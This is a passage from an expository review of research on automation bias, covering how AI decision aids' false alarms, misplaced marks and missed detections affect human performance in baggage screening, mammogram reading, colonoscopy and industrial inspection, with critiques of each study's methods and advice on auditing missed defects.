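In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested professional screeners from one international airport. The number of screeners is 112 in the article's text but 115 in its highlights, and the analysis covers 99. Each screener judged 534 realistic colour X-ray images, with up to 15 seconds per image. Of these images, 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. Screeners had to click on a weapon to get credit for finding it.

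The software framed 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms. For one group of screeners, all the wrong alarms were on harmless bags. For a second group, they were all on bags containing a gun or a knife. A third group had 16 of each. The screeners knew that both kinds of error could happen but not how common each was.

Screeners found about eight percentage points fewer knives when the software misplaced frames on some of the bags with knives than did the group whose wrong alarms were all on harmless bags. Guns are larger and vary less in shape, and only the group with both kinds of error found significantly fewer of them. All three groups found 90 to 93% of the bombs.

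The eight points are an average over all 32 knives, but the software misplaced its frame for only 16 of them in the second group and 8 in the third. If the other knives were unaffected, a misplaced frame reduced detection by about 16 points in the second group and 32 in the third. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the second group may have learned to keep searching, because whenever an alarm was wrong, there was a weapon elsewhere in the bag. In the third group, this was true only half the time. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant, so this explanation is tentative.

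The screeners followed far fewer of the wrong alarms than the correct ones, and did not reject significantly more harmless bags when the software raised more false alarms on them, so they did not simply believe the frames. They seem to have missed the knife after dismissing the framed object, just as students passed a faulty tray after checking a sound chocolate bar. The experiment did not use eye tracking, so it can't show whether screeners stopped searching or looked at the knife without recognising it.

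Huegli and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan in which students missed most of the knives when the mark was in the wrong place. The professionals did much better, but the students saw greyscale images, and Huegli and colleagues think colour may have made the knives easier for the professionals to find. The difference is therefore weak evidence for the value of expertise.

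An airport screener who rejects a bag for the wrong reason may still prevent an omission, because a second screener then opens the bag or tests it for explosives. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an alarm to this second inspection, but still having the first screener search the image for other weapons. They also expect misplaced frames to do more harm in ordinary work, where weapons are rarer. In their test, 24% of the bags contained a weapon, compared with 2 to 4% at real checkpoints, including fictional test weapons. But as in the chocolate factory, a lower base rate would also make misplaced frames rarer.

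### False alarms that look like weapons

A false alarm is harder to dismiss if the marked object resembles a weapon. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues tested this in *Some cues are more equal than others* (2020) with 120 psychology students, who looked for guns and knives in grey X-ray images of bags. Half of the images contained a weapon, and software put a red frame around anything it classified as a weapon. Half of the students got false alarms on objects shaped somewhat like a weapon, such as the support of a suitcase roller, and the others got them on objects such as a plastic box.

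Students who saw the more plausible false alarms had a d' of 2.14, compared with 2.57 for the others, and followed 79% of all alerts instead of 70%. (The article's abstract reverses these results.) Based on the group averages, they reported a weapon in roughly 19% of harmless bags, compared with 7% in the other group. They also found slightly more of the real weapons, so their lower d' came from commission errors. The two groups trusted the software about equally.

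Half of the students had read that the software might mistake a harmless object for a weapon because the two looked similar. The explanation did not improve their detection and made them slower to report weapons. Chavaillaz and colleagues think that longer training with examples and feedback might work better.

They also point out that a more capable detector could make screeners perform worse. Poor software may draw a frame around a plastic box, which anyone can dismiss, while better software may make only the mistakes a person would also make, which are harder to dismiss. Better software should also raise fewer false alarms, so total commission errors could still fall. The radiologists who accepted about half or more of their AI's false alarms may have faced the same difficulty, and their training did not remove it.

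### Overriding correct advice

Workers at Siemens often overruled correct advice when they had only a score, and baggage experiments have found similar behaviour. Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022), in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, asked people to look for knives in colour X-ray images. An automated aid, which was right 93% of the time, displayed a text message saying whether it had found one. The researchers compared the results with several mathematical models of how people might combine the advice with their own judgment. The results most closely matched the least efficient model, in which people defer to the aid at random half the time.

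For example, someone who judges 80% of bags correctly alone and defers to this aid on a random half of all bags would be right about 86.5% of the time. That is better than working alone but worse than copying the aid every time. Boskemper and colleagues found similar results when they changed the timing of the advice, how certain the target was and how often a knife was present. People used the aid less well than in earlier experiments with abstract signals, possibly because someone who searches a cluttered bag and finds no knife takes that as evidence that the aid is wrong, even though they may have overlooked the knife.

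People also override correct advice when there is little to search. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), participants matched faces with an algorithm's help. The algorithm made them more accurate, but on average they were still less accurate than the algorithm alone. Those who said they trusted it improved more than the others, but they also seemed more likely to accept its errors. Encouraging people to trust an AI may therefore lead them to override less of its correct advice but accept more of its wrong advice. The Siemens heatmap reduced both kinds of error, presumably because it helped workers check the advice.

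Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested an aid that also framed the suspected object. Students working with simple "danger" or "safe" messages had a d' about 70% higher than the aid alone when the aid was right 70% of the time, but only 11% higher when it was right 90% of the time. This fits detection theory's prediction that a person adds little to a much better aid. When the messages also showed how certain the most accurate aid was, students did worse than the aid alone. However, only six students worked at each level of accuracy, and Zhou excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid, which biases the comparison in the students' favor.

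### What expertise changes

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared thirty certified screeners with thirty students as they searched grey X-ray images for guns and knives. Half of each group had an aid and could switch between no cue, an indirect cue and a direct cue. The aid never missed a weapon, but it raised false alarms and sometimes framed the wrong object in a bag that contained a weapon.

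The aid raised the students' d' from 1.15 to 1.49 but barely changed the screeners', which went from 2.29 to 2.33. With only 15 people in each group, a modest benefit for screeners could have gone undetected. The screeners' criterion was lower with the aid. The averages imply that they found roughly 84% of the weapons instead of 76%, but wrongly rejected 9% of harmless bags instead of 6%. An airport might consider that an improvement even though the screeners' measured ability to tell the bags apart barely changed.

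Screeners agreed with 76% of the aid's alerts and students with 58%. About 75% of the alerts were correct, so Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experts judge an aid's reliability better. But an expert who ignored the aid would also agree with more of its correct alerts than a novice would, because experts find more weapons on their own. The screeners' higher agreement rate may therefore reflect skill at finding weapons as much as skill at judging the aid.

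Expertise seems to reduce the harm from a wrong cue when the person can quickly judge the marked object and would readily recognise a fault elsewhere. Huegli and colleagues' trained screeners found at least 60% of the bombs that the software missed, because they knew what a bomb's wires and components look like. Expertise helped less when the remaining weapon was a knife. It also did not stop radiologists from accepting false alarms on X-rays, where a harmless shadow can look like a lesion.

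The circuit-board results suggest that experts also need a cue they can check. Factory workers who saw only the score overruled 6.5% of the AI's correct predictions, almost the same as the 7.1% for untrained people. With the heatmap, workers overruled 1.4% and untrained people 4.8%. When both groups had the heatmap, workers accepted only 3% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 21% for untrained people.

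## Studies of mammogram readers

Mammogram readers are radiologists and other trained staff who search for cancers that are rare and often faint. *Why we still miss breast cancers* reports that nearly half of all missed breast cancers are visible in retrospect on earlier images. Many readers now use commercial AI that marks suspicious areas, and researchers have recorded where readers look, which Huegli and colleagues did not do with airport screeners. Studies of mammogram readers can therefore show whether an AI's errors affect the search and decisions of professionals as they affected those of the students in the chocolate experiments.

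A reader who suspects cancer recalls the woman for further tests, which is equivalent to rejecting a product. Medical papers report the hit rate together with specificity, the share of cancer-free mammograms that the reader passes. Higher specificity means fewer commission errors.

### Cancers that early software missed

The question goes back to *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). A British trial had found that CAD did not significantly change the hit rate or specificity, but the trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had failed to mark. Alberdi and colleagues assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. Of those 30, the software had marked 10 correctly, marked only the wrong place on 11, and left 9 unmarked.

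Twenty readers judged these cases with the software's marks and found only 52% of the cancers. To learn whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge them without the marks.

| Correct decisions | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, no mark | 46% | 21% |
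| No cancer, false mark | 87% | 92% |
| No cancer, no mark | 88% | 94% |

The cases were hard, and six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. Even without those six, the hit rate for cancers that the software left unmarked was still lower when readers had the software's marks (33%) than when they didn't (54%).

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the group with marks may just have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That group did worse even on correctly marked cancers, by 9 points, although the difference was not significant. On unmarked cancers it did worse by 25 points, so the lack of marks probably also contributed to the readers' errors.

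The readers with marks had all used the software in the earlier trial, where it rarely left a cancer unmarked. A set of 60 cases in that trial would have included one or two unmarked cancers. The new set had nine, and nobody told the readers about the change. Ten of them later filled in a questionnaire, and five said the marks were more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

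Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the original trial, in which 50 readers had judged every case with and without the software's marks, in random order. They concluded that the trial had found no average effect because gains and losses cancelled out. With marks, the 44 less able readers' detection rate for the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points, while the six most able readers' rate for the 15 difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points. The software had not correctly marked most of these difficult cancers.

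This comparison avoids the problem of separate groups, but the researchers separated easy from difficult cases, and more able from less able readers, after looking at the results. The six readers picked for their high scores without marks might also have scored lower the second time by chance. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this had little influence, but the comparison is still weak evidence that software harms the best readers most.

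### The same question with current AI

Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten readers from England's National Health Service with a median of 14 years' experience. Their full study, *Automation bias in action*, appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. Each reader judged 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI system made by Lunit. The system marked every area it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. An eye tracker recorded the readers' gaze both times.

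On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median hit rate fell from 71% (10 cancers) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p value of 0.002 for this drop. With ten readers, a two-sided version of the test that Taib and colleagues used can produce a value that low only if every reader's hit rate changes in the same direction, so the rate apparently fell for all ten.

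The AI also put false marks on 14 cancer-free cases. On these cases, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so the median reader recalled 11 of the 14 women without AI and eight or nine with it.

The second result is odd because a mark should make readers more willing to recall, as a red light or a "faulty" message does, yet these readers became less willing. One explanation is that a mark with a low score may reassure a reader who already suspects cancer. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, two with scores of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did so with AI.

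The other explanation is that everyone read without AI first, so any change between the rounds could come from reading the cases a second time. If readers were more reluctant to recall women in the second round, they would have found fewer of the missed cancers and wrongly recalled fewer healthy women, and both happened. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports another study that used this order, with similar results. With AI, the hit rate fell by 7%, specificity rose by 28%, and the average reading time dropped from 21 to 13 seconds.

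Some evidence counts against a general effect of repetition. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib and colleagues say that readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. If seeing the cases a second time had caused the change, gaze should also have changed when the AI was right. But only six cases were cancer-free and correctly unmarked, too few to rule out a repetition effect. Having half of the readers start with AI, as Müller and colleagues did with their red boxes, would have settled the question.

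The choice of cases matters even more for interpreting the results. Forty of the 60 cases had cancer. The AI correctly marked 26 of those 40 (65%) and put false marks on 14 of the 20 others (70%), so in this set its marks did not help identify who had cancer. If the missed cancers carried no marks, 14 of the 20 unmarked cases were cancers. (Some may have had a mark in the wrong place, which would make them misplaced highlights.) A reader who expected the AI to perform as it does in ordinary screening would have trusted the absence of a mark far too much. The drop from 71% to 39% therefore shows what can happen when the AI misses a cancer, but not how often that happens.

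Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers set their thresholds to minimize misses, because readers may dismiss false marks. They add that this should not increase the number of marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Only an AI that better distinguishes cancer from healthy tissue could meet both goals. Readers also did not reliably dismiss false marks, since they recalled more than half of the healthy women whose mammograms had them.

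### A large loss with a small change in gaze

On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a fixation being a moment when the eyes rest on one spot. Over a 25-second reading, the difference is less than one fixation. On the cases with false marks, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. (AuntMinnie assigns this second change to the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract and their comments to Hall both assign it to the false marks.)

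In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, treats these figures as the explanation for the missed cancers and writes that the search itself contracted. Taib and colleagues also refer to reduced search effort. But fixations became only 6% less frequent, while the median reader found only slightly more than half as many cancers as before. Such a small drop in frequency can explain the missed cancers only if the lost fixations were the ones that would have landed on them.

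That is possible because an average over the whole image does not show where people looked. In the harder chocolate experiment, misplaced boxes kept many students from looking at the fault, but when the AI missed the fault, students sometimes looked at it and still passed the tray.

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, distinguish three ways in which the absence of a mark from a computer aid can lead to an omission error. The person may search less. They may decide to act on something suspicious, then change their mind because the aid has not marked it, which the instructions for mammogram software forbade. Or they may require stronger evidence before acting without a mark. For example, a mammogram reader who would recall a woman because of a faint shadow when working alone, just to be safe, might instead wait to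 see whether the software marks the shadow, and let it go if it does not.

In detection theory, a fall in the hit rate from 71% to 39% corresponds to raising the criterion by about 0.8 standard deviations, with no change in what the reader looks at. The students in Douer and Meyer's study, who had nothing to search, set their criteria 2.0 standard deviations apart for red and green lights. A higher criterion could therefore account for the whole loss, and it also fits the rise in specificity.

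It seems more likely that most of the loss came from readers seeing a cancer and dismissing it than from failing to look at it. Gaze averages are not enough to confirm this; researchers would need to count how often readers looked at a missed cancer and still passed the case. Making readers search longer will not help if they have already seen the shadow and decided it is harmless.

### A study in which search shrank and detection did not

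A year earlier, a Dutch-led group found a larger change in gaze and no loss of detection. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 breast screening radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Half of the mammograms were cancer cases. The AI scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

| | Without AI | With AI |
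|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Hit rate | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Share of the breast that fixations covered | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Time until the first look at the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s |

The differences in area under the curve, coverage and time spent on the lesion were statistically significant. The other differences were not, although the difference in hit rate was close to significant (p = 0.06).

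With AI, radiologists looked at about one seventh less of the breast and spent a second longer on the lesion, but they did not reach it any sooner. In an interview for RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers compares the marks to visual cues that guide attention. However, the marks seem to have helped radiologists judge the lesion (*d* in Drury's model) more than find it (*s*).

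Gommers also suggests that low AI scores reassured radiologists and helped them read clearly normal cases quickly. The same reassurance may have caused the harm in Taib and colleagues' study. It saves effort when the AI is right but results in a missed cancer when the AI is wrong, so the average result depends on how often each happens.

The two studies are compatible, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that Gommers and colleagues' AI missed 10% of the cancers, and that each miss lowered the radiologists' chance of finding that cancer by 32 points, as in the later study. The misses would then have lowered the overall hit rate by 3.2 points. The hit rate would still have risen by the observed 5.5 points if correct marks had raised it by about 10 points on the other 90% of cancers. If the AI had instead missed 35% of the cancers, as Taib and colleagues' did, the misses would have lowered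 the overall hit rate by about 11 points. Even if the radiologists had then found every cancer that the AI marked, their overall hit rate would hardly have changed.

So radiologists may do well with AI on average and still fail to catch what it misses. A bad result on a set full of AI errors also does not show that the system does harm overall. Gommers told RSNA that the risk from wrong AI information is relatively low because AI now reads mammograms about as well as radiologists do. That argument is reasonable for the average woman, but it offers little reassurance to a woman whose cancer the AI has missed.

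### Wrong ratings, with and without heatmaps

Some systems give an indirect cue by rating the whole mammogram, usually on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists BI-RADS ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

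These large gaps combine the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Measuring how much of the gap is harm would require readings done without AI suggestions.

Pesapane and colleagues (2026) added that comparison and heatmaps. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first alone, then with an AI's rating, and finally with the rating and a heatmap. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the ratings by one category. The radiologists saw the rating before deciding in half of the altered cases, and after deciding, with the chance to revise, in the other half.

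| Altered cases in which the radiologist went along with the AI | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Rating shown first | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| Rating shown after a first decision | 33.9% | 17.2% |

Deciding first gave surprisingly little protection, although the two rows measure slightly different things. The second row includes only radiologists who abandoned a correct decision, while the first may include some who would have made the same mistake alone, since unaided radiologists were wrong on about 14% of the unaltered cases.

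The heatmap halved both rates, whereas a misplaced box nearly doubled omissions in the chocolate experiments. The experiments tested different kinds of error. In the chocolate factory, the AI's verdict was right but the box was in the wrong place. Here the researchers altered the rating and presumably left the heatmap as the AI had produced it, so a radiologist could notice that the colours did not fit the rating. When a real AI misjudges a mammogram, the same faulty calculation produces both the rating and the heatmap, so they are more likely to match. Pesapane himself warns in his article for residents that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

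The order of the rounds was also a problem, because heatmaps always came third, when the radiologists had already read every case twice and may have grown suspicious of the ratings. Juniors followed wrong ratings more often than seniors (41.7% compared with 30.0%), but this difference is only suggestive because the study had two radiologists at each level of experience. It does agree with the results from Dratsch and colleagues' larger sample.

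### From mammograms to products

The effect of an AI miss is the finding most likely to carry over to product inspection. It appeared with software from two eras and in people with years of practice, and a higher criterion does not depend on anything specific to mammograms. An inspector who sees a faint line on a casting, with no mark from the AI, is in much the same position as a reader who sees an unmarked faint shadow. The lack of an AI mark should matter less where every fault is obvious once someone looks at it, as with a missing component on a circuit board.

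Overlapping tissue makes mammograms harder to inspect than most product images. An X-ray flattens the breast into one picture, so normal tissue can hide a cancer or look like one. Experienced readers could not see some of the cancers in Alberdi and colleagues' set, even when they knew where to look and used a magnifying glass. A scratch on a chocolate bar, by contrast, is in plain view, and a more careful search will find it. X-ray inspection of castings or packaged food has the same overlap problem, so it is probably closer to mammography than to inspecting a tray of chocolate.

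The results on false alarms carry over less well to factories, because they depend on what the AI has marked. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false marks on large benign calcifications, which are relatively easy to recognize, but only 21% of those on benign masses. The correction rate should usually be nearer 63% in a factory that has a written specification and a reference image of a sound part. It may be nearer 21% for materials that vary naturally, such as leather or wood.

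Factories can also find out sooner than hospitals when their AI has become worse. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that a software update to the AI or the mammography machine can change the AI's performance without experienced readers noticing. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on local cases. This can be slow, because confirming that a woman was free of cancer took three years of follow-up in the study by Taib and colleagues. A factory that changes a camera or a lamp can test the AI on parts with known defects the same afternoon.

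## Observations of systems in use

On an assembly line at Silverline, a kitchen-appliance company in Turkey, a robot arm passes a camera over the glass and metal surfaces of cooker hoods. An AI system checks the images, marks any suspected defect on a screen and sounds an alert, and an operator decides whether to accept the hood. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) compared this station with the manual inspection it replaced.

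### Faster checks at Silverline

At the new station, checking one hood took 61 seconds instead of 82 and required one operator instead of three. Operators found the work significantly less mentally demanding. Eye tracking showed they looked at the hood 82% fewer times during an inspection (the paper's abstract gives this figure as viewing time). The new station also included a second robot for functional tests, so the AI's marks may account for only part of the time saved.

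The defect detector was about 85% accurate. Most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, where the lit icons on the control panel resembled surface defects. Ünal and colleagues considered this acceptable for a pilot because an operator verifies every flagged region. This check catches false alarms but not the defects that the AI misses, because those aren't flagged. An operator could still find them by inspecting the rest of the hood, but operators now look at the hood far less than they used to.

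An accuracy of 85% is also compatible with almost any miss rate. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 hoods are defective. An AI that flagged 100 sound hoods and missed all 50 defective ones would be right about 850 hoods, or 85%, and most of its errors would be false alarms. Silverline's detector is surely better than that, but Ünal and colleagues report neither its miss rate nor how many defective hoods left the station before and after the change. The station is faster and less tiring, but these results don't show whether it lets more defects through.

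If operators look only where the AI directs them, the AI does the searching (*s* in Drury's model) and the operators only decide (*d*). If the AI flags 90% of defects and the operator confirms 90% of those, their combined hit rate would be 81%, about what a typical inspector achieves alone.

### False calls in electronics

Electronics factories commonly divide the work in a similar way. A machine photographs the solder joints on each circuit board and compares its measurements with limits an engineer has set. Boards within the limits move on, and an operator checks the others. The operator's job is much the same whether or not the machine uses AI.

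Most of the alerts are false. In a case study of its factory in Rastatt, Siemens reports that the machines flagged 40% of boards and that 97.5% of these were "false calls". For every 1,000 boards, an operator would have to check 400 to find 10 defective ones. Siemens sells a remedy for false calls, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but the pattern was similar on another company's production line. Rao, Heidary and Williams (2023), in *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning*, analysed nine days of production in which operators judged about 4% of the flagged pins to be bad.

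These positive predictive values are far lower than the 56% in Dixon and colleagues' gauge experiment, where false alarms already slowed people's responses. A trade article from I-Connect007 says that real defects inevitably escape when operators must verify so many false calls, but it gives no data. That may be true, although a marked joint should be quicker to check than the gauge in the experiment.

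In the production data that Rao and colleagues used, one operator judged whether each pin flagged by the machine was good or bad, and a second operator then used a microscope to examine those judged bad. About 20% of them were sound, so the first operator had made commission errors in rejecting them. Nobody re-examined the pins that the first operator had called good or those that the machine had passed, so the data contain no count of omission errors.

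Some engineers want to add a second program that dismisses likely false calls, to reduce the operators' work. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, tested this on Siemens data in which about 99% of the flagged joints were sound. They wanted a filter to remove at least 40% of the false calls while dismissing no more than 1% of the real defects. Two models met both targets on average when the test data came from the same period as the training data. On five later batches, they dismissed between 5% and 15% of the real defects.

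The measurements had drifted over time, and a random split of old data had hidden the drift. On a working line the failure would be hard to notice, because operators would no longer see the boards the filter dismissed. Pfab and Rothering point out that monitoring the filter requires the human labels it is meant to eliminate.

### What operators say

Interviews reveal problems that production figures do not, but they can't replace a count of errors. *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection* (Aharari, 2026) draws on two systems in food production. One measures and weighs frozen seafood on trays, and the other checks packages on a conveyor for a colour-changing oxygen indicator. Operators of both wanted a stable screen layout, obvious fault signals and a record of the basis for each decision. They also wanted more evidence when the AI was unsure or when an error would be serious.

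Aharari designed displays that, at the suggested settings, show little besides the AI's verdict when the AI is more than 90% confident. This should reduce clutter, but if the AI confidently missed a defect, operators would see a plain "OK" and have little evidence to help them catch the error. Aharari leaves measuring operators' errors, workload and trust to future studies.

After workshops and interviews with companies in the car, aerospace and coatings industries, Oppermann and colleagues describe the loss of human expertise as a major concern for industry. They warn that workers who depend on automation may gradually lose the ability to question its decisions, but they did not measure whether this had happened.

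At Silverline, several operators said they felt less directly engaged once the robots took over part of the task, and they were cautious about leaving quality decisions to the AI. Their confidence in their own ability to do the job hardly changed, averaging 5.13 before and 4.95 at the new station. This caution could protect against over-reliance, but only if operators have the time and a reason to inspect the unmarked areas.

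### Why escaped defects distort the figures

Manufacturers know how many items they rejected but rarely know how many faulty items they passed, which makes the number of rejects hard to interpret.

Suppose 100 items in a batch of 10,000 are faulty, and inspectors working alone reject 80 of them. After the factory introduces an AI, they reject only 70 from a similar batch. A manager who sees fewer rejects may conclude that production has improved, although escaped defects have risen from 20 to 30. If one escaped defect in ten leads to a complaint, complaints will rise from two to three, which is too small a change to notice. A rise in rejects is just as ambiguous, because it could mean better inspection or worse production.

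This problem is worse for the AI's own hit rate. If people examine only flagged items, every fault they confirm is one the AI detected, so its hit rate appears to be 100% however many faults it misses. Retraining the AI on the same data, with every unflagged item labelled as sound, would make the problem worse, because the faulty items it missed would become examples of good products.

A factory can estimate how many faults the AI missed by having auditors thoroughly inspect a random sample of the items it did not flag. If the auditors find *k* faults in *n* items, the best estimate for all *N* unflagged items is *N* × *k* ÷ *n*.

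CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, uses such a sample when it inspects silicon sensors for scratches and dust. In *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface*, Grönroos, Pierini and Chernyavskaya (2023) describe an AI that selects suspicious microscope images for an inspector. They add 10% of the images that the AI classifies as normal. They expect that without these, inspectors would tend to trust the AI and confirm every image as faulty. The sample reveals defects the AI missed and is also meant to keep inspectors attentive.

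To measure the AI's performance, Grönroos and colleagues also had people label all 5,030 images from 15 scans. The AI had missed 12 of the faulty images, or 2.5%. Ten showed light scratches or small dust particles, and two showed kinds of fault that were new to the AI.

Audits also have to be large. The AI had passed about 4,285 images, including the 12 faulty ones. A 10% sample would contain about one of the 12, with a 28% chance (0.9<sup>12</sup>) of containing none, so a single clean audit is weak evidence. As a rule of thumb, if auditors find no faults in *n* items, the true share of faulty items could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. In the earlier example of 10,000 parts, the AI flagged 90 faulty parts and left 9,415 parts unflagged. If an audit of 1,000 unflagged parts found no faults, the batch could still contain 28 missed faults, and the AI's hit rate could be as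 low as 76%. Most factories would need to pool their audits over many batches.

Sampling more heavily from items that the AI almost flagged would find misses sooner, as long as the factory corrects for each item's chance of selection. It should still sample some items that the AI passed with confidence, because an unfamiliar fault may get a low score. Auditors can miss faults too, especially if they know that the AI has passed an item. A microscope or an electrical test is more reliable than looking at the same photograph again. Where operators see every item, the factory should also audit what they passed, since a fault the AI misses matters only if the operators miss it too.

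### Counting escapes in breast screening

Breast screening programmes can count many of the cancers they miss because the women later fall ill. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that is diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled round.

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis, which *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises. The third row is the sum of the first two.

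| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Known cancers, per 1,000 women | 7.95 | 6.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher). Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

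The higher hit rate needs some care, because it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening and only slightly from having fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet the known total was higher with AI. Apart from chance, there are two likely reasons. Some of the extra cancers may have had counterparts in the other group that were still undetected when follow-up ended, in which case the trial did not count every escape and that group's hit rate of 73.8% is too high. Others may never have caused any harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis.

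Because the trial randomly assigned women to reading with or without AI support, it justifies a causal conclusion about the procedure as a whole. It doesn't isolate the effect of the marks, because the AI also assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% went to a single reader. The trial also doesn't show how readers behaved when the AI missed a cancer. The harm that Taib and colleagues found in such cases may also have occurred in Sweden, but if so, it was too small to cancel the benefits.

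The trial also shows that comparing escapes takes a lot of data. Its rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. A larger trial began in England in November 2026 and should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

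Studies without random assignment have also found better screening results with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Differences between the women, or between the radiologists who read their mammograms, could explain part of these gains. Detection rates also exclude missed cancers, just as a factory's reject count excludes defects that inspection missed.

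A Korean study, in which only one radiologist reads each mammogram, is closer to the situation of a single inspector. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that cancer detection was 5.70 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without, with no significant change in recalls. The review pools this study with MASAI and a third trial, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists, but advises against using the pooled result because the three tested different things.

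Individual escapes are also informative. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that 19 of the cancers had not been visible, eight were plain misses, and 19 were in between. An AI marked 16 of the cancers correctly and marked the wrong place in 11 cases. A factory that stores its inspection images could review those of returned products to learn whether the defect was visible, whether the AI had marked the image, and whether the mark was in the right place. But returned products are not a random sample of escapes, so this would not give a miss rate.

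### Does unaided skill decline?

An inspector who works with AI every day may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a Polish study published in 2025 by Budzyn and colleagues, experienced doctors working without AI found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards, according to Sánchez.

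A fall of six percentage points is large, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish that AI caused it. The detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as on the doctor's skill, and the patients examined without AI may have been different in the second period.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

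| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

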